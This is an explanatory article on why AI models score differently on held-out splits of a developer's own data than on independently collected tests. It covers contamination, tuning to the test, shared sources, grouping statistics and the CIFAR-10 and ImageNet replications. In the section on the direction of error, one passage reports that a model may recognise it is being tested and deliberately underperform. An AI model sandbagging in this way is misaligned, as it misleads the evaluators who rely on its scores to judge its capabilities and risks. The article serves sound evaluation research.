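# Independently Collected Tests and Held-Out Splits in the Assessment of Frontier AI Models

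## Held-out splits and independently collected tests

Developers test machine learning models on examples that were not used in training. A held-out split is a part of the developer's own dataset that is set aside for testing, usually at random. An independently collected test consists of new data gathered by a separate effort with its own sources, writers and labellers. The same model often scores differently on the two, and commonly worse on the independently collected test. The difference can come from the shared origin of the training and held-out data, and from other causes such as harder questions. How much each contributes matters to anyone who relies on a developer's figures to judge what a model can do or how safe it is.

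### Training, tuning and testing

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In training, an algorithm runs the model on examples with known answers and changes the parameters a little at a time to bring the outputs closer to those answers. The developer makes other choices, such as how long to train, by comparing several trained versions on a second set of examples, a step known as tuning. A third set, the test set, is used for the final measurement.

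Researchers hold some data back from training because a high score on the training data can come from storing the answers rather than learning. A program that stored every training example with its answer would score 100% on those examples and be useless on anything else.

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants a filter that sorts a chatbot's incoming prompts into harmful and harmless. It gathers and labels 10,000 prompts of both kinds and sets 2,000 aside at random. It trains the filter on 7,000 of the rest and tunes it on the last 1,000. The filter sorts 1,960 of the 2,000 held-out prompts correctly, and the developer reports 98% accuracy. Then a university group that has never seen the developer's data writes 500 prompts of its own and runs the filter on them. The filter sorts 440 of these correctly, or 88%.

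The score on the developer's test is ten points higher than the score on the independently collected one. This gap is too large to be explained by luck in the choice of prompts, because the 95% margin of error is about 0.6 points for the developer's score and about 3 points for the university's.

### What a random split preserves

Random selection gives each of the 10,000 prompts a one-in-five chance of landing in the test set. If one contractor wrote 3,000 of them, about 600 of those end up in the test set and about 2,400 are left for training and tuning. Both sets also reflect the same sources, the same rule for throwing out unclear cases, and the same labellers' habits. So 98% is a good estimate of how the filter would do on another 2,000 prompts that the same people gathered in the same way. It is a less reliable estimate for prompts from the chatbot's users, which are not produced that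 way.

Researchers assume, usually without saying so, that a model that makes few errors on a test set will do about as well on future examples from the same distribution, meaning the same population of possible examples with the same frequencies. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) state this assumption explicitly in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* and add that essentially all empirical evaluation in machine learning rests on it.

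Suppose a developer took its harmful prompts from a contractor who writes blunt one-line commands, and its harmless ones from office email. A filter could then score well on a held-out split by telling commands from emails. Fomin (2026) studied this problem in *When Benchmarks Lie*, using 18 public datasets of attacks and ordinary prompts. Many of them held only malicious or only benign items, so any feature that identified the dataset also gave away the label. Fomin measured the classifiers by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random benign one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One classifier reached 0.996 when the test prompts were random portions of the same datasets, and 0.912 when Fomin tested it on each dataset in turn after leaving that dataset out of training, which means it ranked about 4 pairs in 1,000 wrongly in the first setting and 88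 in the second.

Some splits fail even at their own narrow purpose. Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026), in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, audited the 128 datasets of the UCR archive, a standard benchmark for classifying sequences of measurements such as heart traces. In 41 of them, the test set was not independent of the training set. Some test sets contained exact duplicates of training data. In PowerCons, for example, 67 of the 180 test series also appeared in the training set. Some test sets shared sources with the training set. One task was to recognise hand movements in people new to the classifier, but all five people in the data appeared in both sets. For 65 datasets, the records were too incomplete to check whether the sources overlapped.

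In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 and found that one recurring concern was random splits that give overly optimistic results. They also report that there is no single right way to split data, because the choice depends on what the evaluation is for.

### Where the split returns in frontier models

A frontier language model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time, has no single split between training and test data. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of text, adjusts it on smaller sets of examples of wanted behaviour (fine-tuning), and tests it on dozens of benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with scoring rules. Held-out splits still appear, at a smaller scale, in several parts of this process.

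Safety classifiers, the filters that surround a chatbot, are the clearest case, because developers often build them just as in the invented example. Fine-tuning is another case. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) presents a patch that restores safe behaviour in models that others have fine-tuned. It uses about 60% of each benchmark's prompts to construct the patch and the other 40% to score it, and it states that the result measures "within-suite generalization", not transfer to a different kind of prompt. Internal test suites raise the same issue when the same staff write the fine-tuning and test prompts, or when the writers of both work from the same list of hazards. Public benchmarks raise it too, because many have a training part and a test part from one collection, and a developer may legitimately train on the training part.

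### Secrecy and independence

A private test is one whose questions are hidden from developers and the public, regardless of who collected them. Such a test can still be a random split of the developer's own data, so secrecy does not guarantee independence, though the two are easily confused. If the invented developer had hidden its 2,000 prompts from its own engineers, the prompts would still reflect the contractor's habits.

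Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, published GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 school math problems split into a training part and a test part. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from any language model. They kept this set, GSM1k, private at first and promised to release it later. The questions are now public on Scale AI's *gsm1k* page on a data-sharing site, but GSM1k is still a test collected separately from GSM8K.

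Whether a test is independent depends on the model as well as the test, as *AILuminate*, a safety benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons, shows. Three outside suppliers wrote its prompts. According to *AILuminate* (2025), MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from the same pool, a practice set for developers and a confidential official set for grading. The official set is a separate collection for a developer that never used the practice set, but it is a held-out split for one that tuned its model on the practice set, even if MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret.

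Private tests can also leak, because an outsider ordinarily has to send the questions to the company's servers to test a commercial model. Zhang and colleagues did this, trusting that companies typically do not train on such traffic. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes Google's remedy, a sealed computing environment in which outside partners run confidential benchmarks on a Gemini Flash Lite model. Google cannot see the prompts, and the partners cannot see the model's parameters. This prevents the leak but does not affect who writes the questions or from what material, which is a separate issue for outside evaluators.

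| | Same collection as the training or tuning data | Separate collection |
|---|---|---|
| **Public** | GSM8K's test problems, for a model trained on its training problems (Cobbe and colleagues) | GSM1k since its release (Scale AI) |
| **Private** | The official *AILuminate* prompts, for a model tuned on the practice prompts (*AILuminate*) | The partners' confidential benchmarks in Google's pilot (Isaac and colleagues) |

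Keeping a test set secret and collecting one independently guard against different errors. Recht and colleagues imagine a benchmark whose makers split one collection into two test sets and hide one for several years. If a model did well on the open set and badly on the hidden one, the gap would show that questions had leaked or that the model had been tuned to the test. Comparing the scores would not reveal quirks that both sets share.

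### Why two tests disagree

One possible cause of the university's lower figure is contamination, the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in a model's training data. It often happens by accident. *Baszta* (2026) reports that the developers of a Polish safety classifier planned to test it on six public benchmarks but found that their training data included the test portion of one of them, PL-Guard. They had to drop 149 of the 1,000 test items in another. They found the overlap only when they traced the training data source by source. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns that training on a benchmark's format alone may also raise scores.

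Adaptive overfitting is the gain in score that comes from repeatedly choosing models by their results on the same test, and it can occur without a leak. Suppose the invented developer trained 40 versions of its filter, each with a true accuracy of 97.2%, and reported the one that scored highest on the 2,000 held-out prompts. If the versions' errors were independent, the highest score would be about 98%. This would inflate the reported accuracy, but it would explain less than one point of the ten-point difference.

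Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested or used on, can also contribute to the gap. The university's students may write long, polite requests where the contractors wrote commands. If the filter learned to spot commands, it scored 98% partly because its training and test prompts were collected together. That part of the gap is inflation, as are the parts caused by leaks and by tuning to the test. If the students' prompts are harder for any filter, the resulting part of the gap is not inflation. The same is true of any part caused by a difference in harness, meaning the prompts, tools, budget and control code used to run a model on a test.

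A real counterpart of the invented filter shows how hard these causes are to separate. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier for which Meta labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, then split them at random, with three quarters for training and one quarter for testing. The researchers measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, another measure on which 1 is perfect. Llama Guard scored 0.945 on Meta's own test prompts, 0.847 on a set from OpenAI and 0.626 on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between users and chatbots. OpenAI's moderation tool scored higher on OpenAI's set (0.856) than on Meta's (0.764).

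Each tool did best on its own company's test, but that advantage doesn't explain all of Llama Guard's fall from 0.945 on Meta's test to 0.626 on ToxicChat. Perspective, an older tool for moderating online comments that was built on neither company's set, also fell between those two tests, from 0.728 to 0.532. If its fall of about 0.20 reflects how much harder ToxicChat is, about 0.12 of Llama Guard's fall of 0.32 is due to other factors. This estimate is crude because the scores also depend on the share of unsafe items in a test. One of the other factors is that Meta and OpenAI draw the line between safe and unsafe in different places. When Inan and colleagues added a description of OpenAI's categories and a few examples to Llama Guard's instructions, its score on OpenAI's set rose to 0.872, higher than that of OpenAI's own tool.

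### Why the direction of error matters

A ten-point error does different harm depending on what the test measures. On a safety test, the dangerous error is one that makes a system look safer than it is. If a filter's error rate is the same for harmful prompts as for all prompts, out of 100,000 harmful prompts it lets 2,000 through at 98% accuracy and 12,000 at 88%. A company that believes the 98% figure may leave out a second safeguard. *AILuminate* uses an automatic grader designed to pass as few unsafe answers as possible, even though that means it wrongly marks many safe ones as unsafe.

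For dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, a score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. Contamination and shared collection push capability scores up, which errs on the side of caution, but a weak harness pushes them down. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute test in which allowing the model to process ten times as much text raised its performance on simulated network attacks by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and deliberately underperform. So if an outsider reports a lower capability score than the developer, the lower score is not necessarily more accurate.

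### The kinds of evidence

One pair of scores is not enough to determine how much of the gap between them is inflation. Statistical theory divides the gap into terms that researchers can measure separately. Replica test sets follow the collection procedure of an older test as closely as possible, so adaptive overfitting should stand out. Fresh and private versions of language model benchmarks should expose contamination in much the same way. Tests at new sites, such as hospitals that supplied no training data, introduce all at once the changes that occur when a model is in use. In a leave-one-source-out test, developers train on all data sources but one and test on the one left out, repeating this for each source. The questions can stay the same while only the training data change, which rules out harder questions as the explanation.

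Comparisons of developers' scores with those of outside evaluators, and separate audits of safety behaviour, are the least controlled evidence because the questions, harness and graders may all differ at once. They are also the most directly relevant to frontier models. The conclusions they can support depend on how the auditors work, and above all on where they get their questions.

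## What theory says about the gap between two tests

Recht and colleagues compare tests by loss, the share of items that a model gets wrong. The invented filter, with 98% accuracy on the developer's prompts and 88% on the university's, has losses of 0.02 and 0.12. They divide the difference between the loss on an old test and the loss on a new one into three parts:

L(S) − L(S′) = (L(S) − L(D)) + (L(D) − L(D′)) + (L(D′) − L(S′))

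S is the old test set and S′ is the new one. D is the distribution of all the examples that the old test's collection procedure could have produced, and D′ is the corresponding distribution for the new test. L(S) and L(S′) are a model's measured losses on the two test sets. L(D) and L(D′) are the losses the same model would have over the whole of D and D′, which nobody can observe directly.

The adaptivity gap, L(S) − L(D), is the difference between the model's error rate on the old test and its error rate on the population that test was drawn from. The old test understates the population error rate if the developer chose the model by its score on S or trained it on items from S. Chance in the selection of S also contributes to this gap. The distribution gap, L(D) − L(D′), is the systematic difference between the model's error rates on the old and new populations. The sampling gap, L(D′)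 − L(S′), which Recht and colleagues call the generalization gap, comes from chance in the selection of the new test items.

Suppose the filter's true loss is 0.028 on prompts like the developer's and 0.115 on prompts like the university's. The adaptivity gap is then −0.008, the distribution gap −0.087 and the sampling gap −0.005, for a total of −0.10. Of the 10-point drop in accuracy, 0.8 points come from tuning and luck on the old test, 8.7 from the change of population and 0.5 from luck on the new test.

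The formula is true for any values of L(D) and L(D′), because each is added once and subtracted once. It doesn't give those values, and two scores from one model are not enough to separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap. Recht and colleagues therefore compared many models. If tuning to the test were the main cause of the drop in scores, later models should lose more on a new test, because their designers had more results to tune against. However, the later image classifiers in their study lost less. Recht and colleagues concede that this comparison would miss an adaptivity gap of the same size in every model.

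The distribution gap, L(D) − L(D′), also cannot settle whether a developer's score is inflated, because it combines two effects. The independently collected test may be harder for every filter, and the developer's filter may lose an advantage it had when its training and test data were collected together.

### What a random split guarantees

An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits the part of the difference that is due to luck. For a fixed model and n test items drawn independently from D, it states:

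P(|A(S) − A(D)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

A(S) is the model's accuracy on the test, A(D) is its accuracy on all of D, and t is any margin of error. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives the margin at 95% confidence, t = √(ln 40 / 2n). For a random test of 10,000 items, t is 0.0136, so the score is within about 1.4 points of the model's accuracy on D in at least 95% of draws. The bound is conservative because it holds for every possible accuracy. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the usual approximation gives a margin of 0.4 points.

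Every term in the inequality refers to D. A test of a million items would reduce the margin to 0.14 points, but the result still wouldn't apply to D′. The guarantee from a random split therefore covers only performance on more data from the same collection procedure.

Even that modest claim goes beyond the questions in the test. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the broader universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the estimate of generalized accuracy has to allow for luck in the choice of questions. Generalized accuracy still covers only questions from D.

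The guarantee also requires the model to be fixed before anyone looks at its test score, so it does not cover adaptive overfitting. If all 40 versions of the invented filter were fixed in advance, a valid margin for the best of them on 2,000 prompts would be 4.3 points instead of 3.0.

The possible error is larger if the developer uses earlier scores to design each new version. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) gives the worst case for a two-way classification task: after k versions are tested on n items, the score can be too high by on the order of √(k/n). With 40 versions and 2,000 items, that is about 14 points, up to a constant factor. Reaching the worst case takes a deliberate attack that uses the scores to work out the answers, and the overestimate is smaller when there are more than two classes.

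Ordinary developers seem to stay far from this limit. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Entrants could check their scores repeatedly on one held-out set, and a second set, used only once, decided the final ranking. One explanation, from Recht and colleagues, is that standard training methods produce a limited range of similar models, which leaves less room for choosing one that scores well by chance.

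### Many items from few sources

Hoeffding's bound treats the 10,000 items as independent draws. In practice they often come from a handful of websites, contractors or older datasets, and a model tends to do well or badly on a whole source at once. A simple model of this is:

score on a source = m + u + b

Here m is the model's average accuracy over all the sources that might matter. The source effect u is how much easier or harder this source is for the model than average. The bonus b applies only if the source also supplied training data, and it includes everything the model gained from seeing that source's patterns.

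Suppose a model scores 95% on 10,000 held-out items from six sources, all of which also supplied training data, and that source effects have a standard deviation of 5 points. Sampling the items gives a 95% margin of error of 0.4 points. Sampling the sources gives a margin of 4.0 points, because the mean of six source effects has a standard error of 5/√6, or 2.0 points. If the developer has to estimate that standard deviation from the same six sources, the margin rises to 5.2 points.

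The survey statistician Leslie Kish expressed this as a formula called the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to model testing. Grouping multiplies the variance of an average by 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. In the example, n is 1,667, so even a ρ of 0.053 gives a factor of about 89. The 10,000 items therefore provide about as much evidence about new sources as 113 items that each came from a different source.

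Grouping affects standard errors on real benchmarks too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recalculated the standard errors of Anthropic models' scores on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Allowing for the grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which asks the same math problems in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

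The Python library *evalci* (2026) can make this correction automatically. It estimates the margin by drawing whole groups at random many times and recalculating the score for each draw. But according to GYROval, corrections of this kind tend to give margins that are too narrow when there are too few groups. It puts the usual minimum at about 50, and six sources are far below that.

No such correction can detect the bonus, b, because all six sources supplied training data and every test drawn from them includes it. If b is 4 points, the best estimate for a new source is 91%, not 95%, and adding more items or more training sources to the test would not reveal the difference. To detect the bonus, the developer has to test the model on a source that it left out of training or that someone else supplies.

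One outside source is not enough to measure b, either. The difference between the developer's score and the score on one new source contains the bonus, the average effect of the six old sources and the effect of the new one. If source effects have a spread of 5 points, they alone give this difference a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Even with no inflation, the outside score could be 10 points lower than the developer's, or 10 points higher if the scale left room. An outside test from a single group of writers removes the bonus but adds a large source effect of its own. Several small outside tests from different groups are therefore more informative than one large one.

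In the extreme case, every source is either all harmful or all harmless, as many of the datasets in Fomin's study were. A filter trained on three collections of attacks and three of ordinary office prompts can then reach 100% accuracy on a random split just by recognising which collection each prompt came from. Hoeffding's bound still holds, because the filter would be right on nearly all further prompts from those six collections. On a seventh collection, the filter would classify each prompt according to which of the six it most resembled, and if that resemblance had nothing to do with harm, it would do no better than guessing.

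### A random split that leaked

A source can be as small as one person. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier trained to distinguish healthy speech, several types of aphasia (a language disorder caused by brain damage) and garbled machine output. Most of the 2,843 texts were transcripts from AphasiaBank, which has more than one recording of most of its speakers. The researchers trained 20 versions of the classifier, each on a different random split of the texts.

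Across the 20 splits, 89.2% of the human transcripts in the test part came from a speaker who was also in the training part, with between 446 and 475 of 517 in each split. Between 146 and 170 of the 569 test texts in each split were exact copies of training texts.

The classifier was right on 88.6% of all held-out texts and on 83.3% of those that occurred only once in the data. This 5.3-point difference overstates the effect of duplication. The researchers point out that most duplicates were healthy speech, which the classifier recognises easily, so removing them leaves a harder mix. Reweighting the unduplicated texts to match the class shares of the full set gives an accuracy of 87.2%, so duplication accounts for about 1.4 points.

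The researchers did not repeat the experiment with splits by speaker, so it is unknown how much the shared speakers raised the accuracy. The 83.3% still includes whatever the classifier gained from training on other transcripts of the same people. A clinic would use such a classifier on new patients, and neither figure measures its accuracy on them.

### The causes of a gap

For a frontier model, a gap between a developer's score and an outsider's can have all of the following causes at once.

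| Cause | What happens | Place in the breakdown | Inflation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions | The training data contain test items or close copies | Adaptivity gap | Yes |
| Tuning to the test | The developer picks versions by their scores on the test | Adaptivity gap | Yes |
| Shared sources | The same writers, sites or templates supply training and test items | Distribution gap | Yes |
| Shared grader | The same grader rewards answers in training and scores them in the test | None | Yes |
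| Difficulty | The new items are harder for any model | Distribution gap | No |
| Harness | The tests differ in prompts, tools, budget or control code | None | No |
| Chance | One test happens to contain easier items | Adaptivity gap for the old test, sampling gap for the new | No |

The breakdown has no term for graders or harnesses because the formula assumes that both tests use the same model and scoring rule. A model with a search tool and a large budget is in effect a different system from the same model without them.

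A grader can contribute to a gap between two tests with or without inflating a score. Many developers use a language model to score answers, and such graders have biases. Dhar and colleagues list, among other problems, graders that favour text resembling the output of their own underlying model and graders whose verdicts depend on the length or order of the answers. A model that learned from a grader's verdicts may have learned its biases too, which would inflate the model's score on a test that uses the same grader. If an outside tester's grader is stricter with every model, that also produces a gap, but no score is inflated.

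Differences in where companies such as Meta and OpenAI draw the line between safe and unsafe are a borderline case. The higher score on one company's test is the right one for a customer who wants that company's policy enforced, but for a regulator interested in harm as most people understand it, part of that score reflects shared labelling.

### Subtracting the difficulty

A reference group can separate difficulty from inflation, as Perspective did roughly in the comparison with Llama Guard. The group takes both tests and must have had no exposure to either, or to the collection behind them. It can consist of people, or of a model that predates the tests. If the group scores lower on the new test, the new test is harder, and the tester subtracts that fall from the model's:

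excess = (model's old score − model's new score) − (reference's old score − reference's new score)

For example, a model might score 80% on the developer's test and 65% on an outsider's, while the reference scores 75% and 68%. The model falls by 15 points and the reference by 7, so the estimated inflation is 8 points.

Such estimates need a lot of data because they combine four scores, each with its own error. The variance of a score p on n items is p(1 − p)/n. With 500 items per score, the four variances add up to 0.00159, so the standard error of the excess is 4.0 points and its 95% margin is 7.8 points. The true excess could be anywhere from almost zero to about 16 points. Reducing the margin to 4 points would take about 1,900 items per score, and reducing it to 2 points would take about 7,600. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true excess of 8 points, the tester needs about 970 items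 per score.

The margin is smaller when the model and the reference answer the same questions, because they tend to get the same ones wrong and part of the luck cancels out. For this reason, Miller recommends analysing the difference on each question. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, a value he uses for illustration, the margin in the example shrinks from 7.8 to 5.5 points. This margin still allows only for luck in the choice of questions, and source effects widen it again if three people wrote all the new ones.

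### When the subtraction misleads

If there is no clean model (one that has not trained on the test) for comparison, a difference in difficulty between two tests can look exactly like a leak of test questions into the training data. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared accuracy on original test questions with accuracy on reworded versions. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, clean models scored about 21 points higher on the originals, a gap as large as that for models deliberately trained on the test questions. The rewording had made the questions harder for all the models, and subtracting a clean model's gap removed this effect.

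Clean reference models are scarce, however. In a set of 12 models that Xiao and Cheng examined, 9 of the 11 benchmarks had no clean reference, since almost every model was newer than almost every benchmark. A larger set of 69 models did not solve the problem. The few that predated the benchmarks were old and weak, and the estimated effect on the math test GSM8K changed sign depending on how Xiao and Cheng averaged it.

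If the reference model was also trained on the old test, the subtraction removes inflation along with difficulty. An excess of zero may therefore mean that both models are clean or that both gained equally from leaks. Xiao and Cheng acknowledge that their method cannot detect contamination that is uniform across models. Exposure to the new test causes a different error by raising the model's new score, which shrinks the gap. In Xiao and Cheng's data, models trained on the reworded questions had an excess of −9 points, so they appeared less contaminated than a clean model. A third set of newly generated questions revealed their contamination.

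The reference must not have been trained on the old test's questions or on other data from the same collection. Suppose the reference is another filter trained on the same contractor's prompts. It gets the same advantage from familiar sources on the old test and loses it on the university's test, so the loss looks like a difference in difficulty. This doesn't affect the measurement of leaks, but it hides the effect of shared collection.

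Plain subtraction further assumes that harder questions cost every model the same number of points. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which they do not. Each item has a difficulty, and a test-taker with skill s has an accuracy of

Φ((s − d) / √(1 + v²))

where d is the average difficulty of the items, v is the spread of their difficulty, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which converts any number into a probability. The curve flattens near 100%, so the same increase in difficulty costs a strong model fewer points. If v is the same on both tests, the increase that takes the reference from 75% to 68% would take a model at 80% to 73.7%. The excess in the example becomes 8.7 points instead of 8, which hardly matters. But a model at 95% should fall by only 2.5 points. Subtracting the reference's 7 would hide 4.5 points of inflation.

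Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, use a fitted curve instead of subtracting the new test score directly from the old one. They ran 20 reference models on both tests and fitted a smooth curve that converts a score on the new test into the expected score on the old one. In their illustration, a model scores 72% on the old test and 60% on the new, a gap of 12 points. A score of 60% on the new test normally goes with 37% on the old one, so the model's old score is 35 points higher than expected. The 12-point gap misses most of this inflation because the new test is much easier.

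Dekoninck and colleagues use "contamination" for any such excess, whatever its cause, including tuning to the test. The kind of inflation they measure depends on the new test. Reworded questions reveal memorised wording, newly generated questions of the same type reveal memorised items, and a different benchmark for the same task reveals skill specific to one benchmark. They regard that last kind as the least severe and the hardest to interpret, since two benchmarks may also measure slightly different things.

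Another approach is to match items by difficulty before comparing scores. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses a model's internal signals to find items it appears to have seen, then compares its accuracy on those with its accuracy on items that look unfamiliar. The familiar items may simply be easier, because easy questions are more likely to be copied around the internet. To correct for this, the paper proposes rating each item by the share of older or verifiably clean models that answer it correctly, then choosing equally hard items for both groups, so this approach also depends on having clean models.

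Using people as the reference avoids the problem of exposure, but people and models may find different questions hard. NIST analyzed 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found only a weak relationship between how hard a question was for the models and how hard its writer had rated it. If a new test is harder for models but not for people, human scores will not fall, and subtracting the human change from the models' drop will count the whole drop as inflation.

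When people serve as a reference, they also have to be measured on both tests. The aphasia researchers ran their classifier on text from language models altered to imitate patients. In the five-way task, it matched at least one of two experts' labels on 62% of the answers, down from 88.6% on held-out texts. The experts matched each other on 76%, so the new material was hard for people as well. Without the same experts' agreement rate on the original transcripts, we can't subtract the drop in human agreement from the classifier's 27-point drop, so we don't know how much of the classifier's drop came from harder text.

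## Image test sets rebuilt by their original recipe

Researchers began rebuilding test sets because they worried that reusing the same ones could inflate scores. Entrants had already seen this happen on Kaggle, where a second, hidden test set decides the final ranking of each contest. *The Ladder* (2015), by Blum and Hardt, cites numerous forum posts about public scores that were higher than the final ones. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on detecting the Higgs boson in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and led the public ranking but finished eighth in the final one.

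The standard academic image tests had no hidden second set, so Recht and colleagues made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs on which researchers had competed for almost ten years. Their first paper, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), covered only CIFAR-10, and the 2019 study added ImageNet.

### Rebuilding CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. The test set consists of 10,000 of them. Its makers took the images from Tiny Images, a pool of 80 million pictures that search engines had returned for about 75,000 keywords. They paid students to pick out pictures that fitted each class, then checked the choices and removed near-duplicates.

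The pool still held unused pictures, so Recht and colleagues could repeat each step. They traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its keyword and listed the 25 most common keywords in each class. One author took the students' role, looking through the existing CIFAR-10 images for each keyword and choosing new candidates from the unused pictures according to the original instruction sheet. A second author took the researchers' role and threw out unclear pictures from the roughly 9,000 candidates. The team drew about 2,000 of the remaining pictures at random, in the same keyword proportions as CIFAR-10, and removed any that nearly duplicated an original image. They ran no classifier on the new set, CIFAR-10.1, until it was complete.

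Every classifier was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points. The best fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and VGG, a widely used older network, fell from 93.0% to 84.9%.

Recht and colleagues found no simple explanation for the drop. About 8% of the old test images nearly duplicated training images, but that accounts for only 0.6 points of the drop for a model like VGG. Retuning a VGG network raised its score on the new set by half a point at most. A network they trained to tell old test images from new ones was right 53.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. Nine graduate students labelled the images that were hardest for models in each set, and averaged 0.8 points higher on the new ones. Adding half the new set to the training data raised accuracy on the other half from 84.9% to 85.4% at best. That last result is weak evidence, because the 1,000 added images increased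 the training data by only 2%.

In one check, Recht and colleagues divided the 50,000 training images into five parts and tested on each part in turn, after training on the other four and the old test images. VGG scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the five parts, about the same as on the official test. Testing on five more random held-out splits of the old collection therefore did not reveal that accuracy would drop by more than eight points on new images from the same pool.

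### Rebuilding ImageNet

ImageNet's standard version has 1,000 classes and 1.2 million training images. Most papers report accuracy on its 50,000 validation images, so Recht and colleagues rebuilt that part. The validation images come almost entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr, while the training images came from several search engines, so even the original was not a strictly random split. The rebuilding had five steps:

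1. Recht and colleagues searched Flickr for each class name and its synonyms. They started with photographs from the year after the original collection ended, because ImageNet might have used up the best earlier ones. With some wider searches, they gathered 208,145 candidates.
2. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw grids of 48 images and ticked those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each image. Every grid also included at least six of the original validation images.
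3. The researchers calculated each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who ticked it. The original images had an average of 0.71.
4. For each class, they sorted the original images into five bands of selection frequency and drew ten candidates in the same proportions. If 40% of a class's original images fell between 0.6 and 0.8, four of its ten new images came from that band.
5. They reviewed all 10,000 images by hand and replaced wrong or duplicate ones, repeating the process until the set stopped changing after 33 rounds.

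On the resulting test, ImageNetV2, accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower than on the original. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

Recht and colleagues also drew two other versions from the same candidates, with different rules for step 4.

| Version | Rule for choosing ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Same spread of selection frequencies as the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
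| Threshold0.7 | Any image with a selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | The ten images with the highest selection frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three versions consist of correctly labelled Flickr photographs that most workers recognised, yet average accuracy is about 14 points higher on the easiest version than on the hardest. That is roughly the difference between the best and worst convolutional networks (the standard design for image classifiers) that Recht and colleagues tested, excluding AlexNet, the earliest, and a few built to match it. The filtering rule alone could therefore cause a ten-point gap between a model's scores on a developer's test and on an outsider's.

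### Why tuning to the test is an unlikely cause

On both benchmarks, new accuracy rose with old accuracy in a nearly straight line. Recht and colleagues fitted these formulas, in percentages:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The 95% intervals for the slopes are 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19. On CIFAR-10, an improvement from 93% to 97% on the old test corresponds to an improvement from 84.5% to 91.2% on the new test. The ranking of models hardly changed between the two tests.

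Growing overfitting to the old test would have produced a slope below 1 and pushed the most heavily tuned models down the ranking. CIFAR-10 had the steeper slope of the two, although overfitting should have been clearest there because the dataset is small enough for many groups to run experiments on it with little compute.

A uniformly harder test can produce a slope above 1 even if newer models are no more robust to change, because the difficulty curve that Recht and colleagues propose flattens near 100%. If VGG's fall from 93.0% to 84.9% sets the increase in difficulty, the curve predicts new-test scores of 95.6% for the best CIFAR-10 model and 73.2% for a method from before convolutional networks that scored 85.6% on the old test. The measured scores are 95.5% and 73.1%. On ImageNet, the same calculation from another VGG network predicts 72.7% for the best model, which scored 72.2%, within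 the margin of error. The harder test is enough to explain the pattern, so any tuning effect that grew over the years would have to be small.

The slope cannot rule out a tuning effect of equal size in every model. For CIFAR-10, the experiment with five splits is evidence against such an effect, because the models did just as well on images that had never been in the official test set. This evidence is not conclusive, since developers may also have tuned on parts of the training set.

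### How noisy matching made ImageNetV2 harder

Recht and colleagues matched selection frequencies so that the new images would be as easy to recognise as the old ones. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed that this matching made the new images harder, because a selection frequency based on ten workers is only a rough estimate of how recognisable an image is.

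Suppose 90% of all workers would tick any clear image and 60% would tick any unclear one. The old test has already been filtered, so it has 900 clear images and 100 unclear ones. The unfiltered candidate pool has 300 clear images and 700 unclear ones. Ten workers judge each image, and the researchers match old images that got eight ticks with candidates that also got eight.

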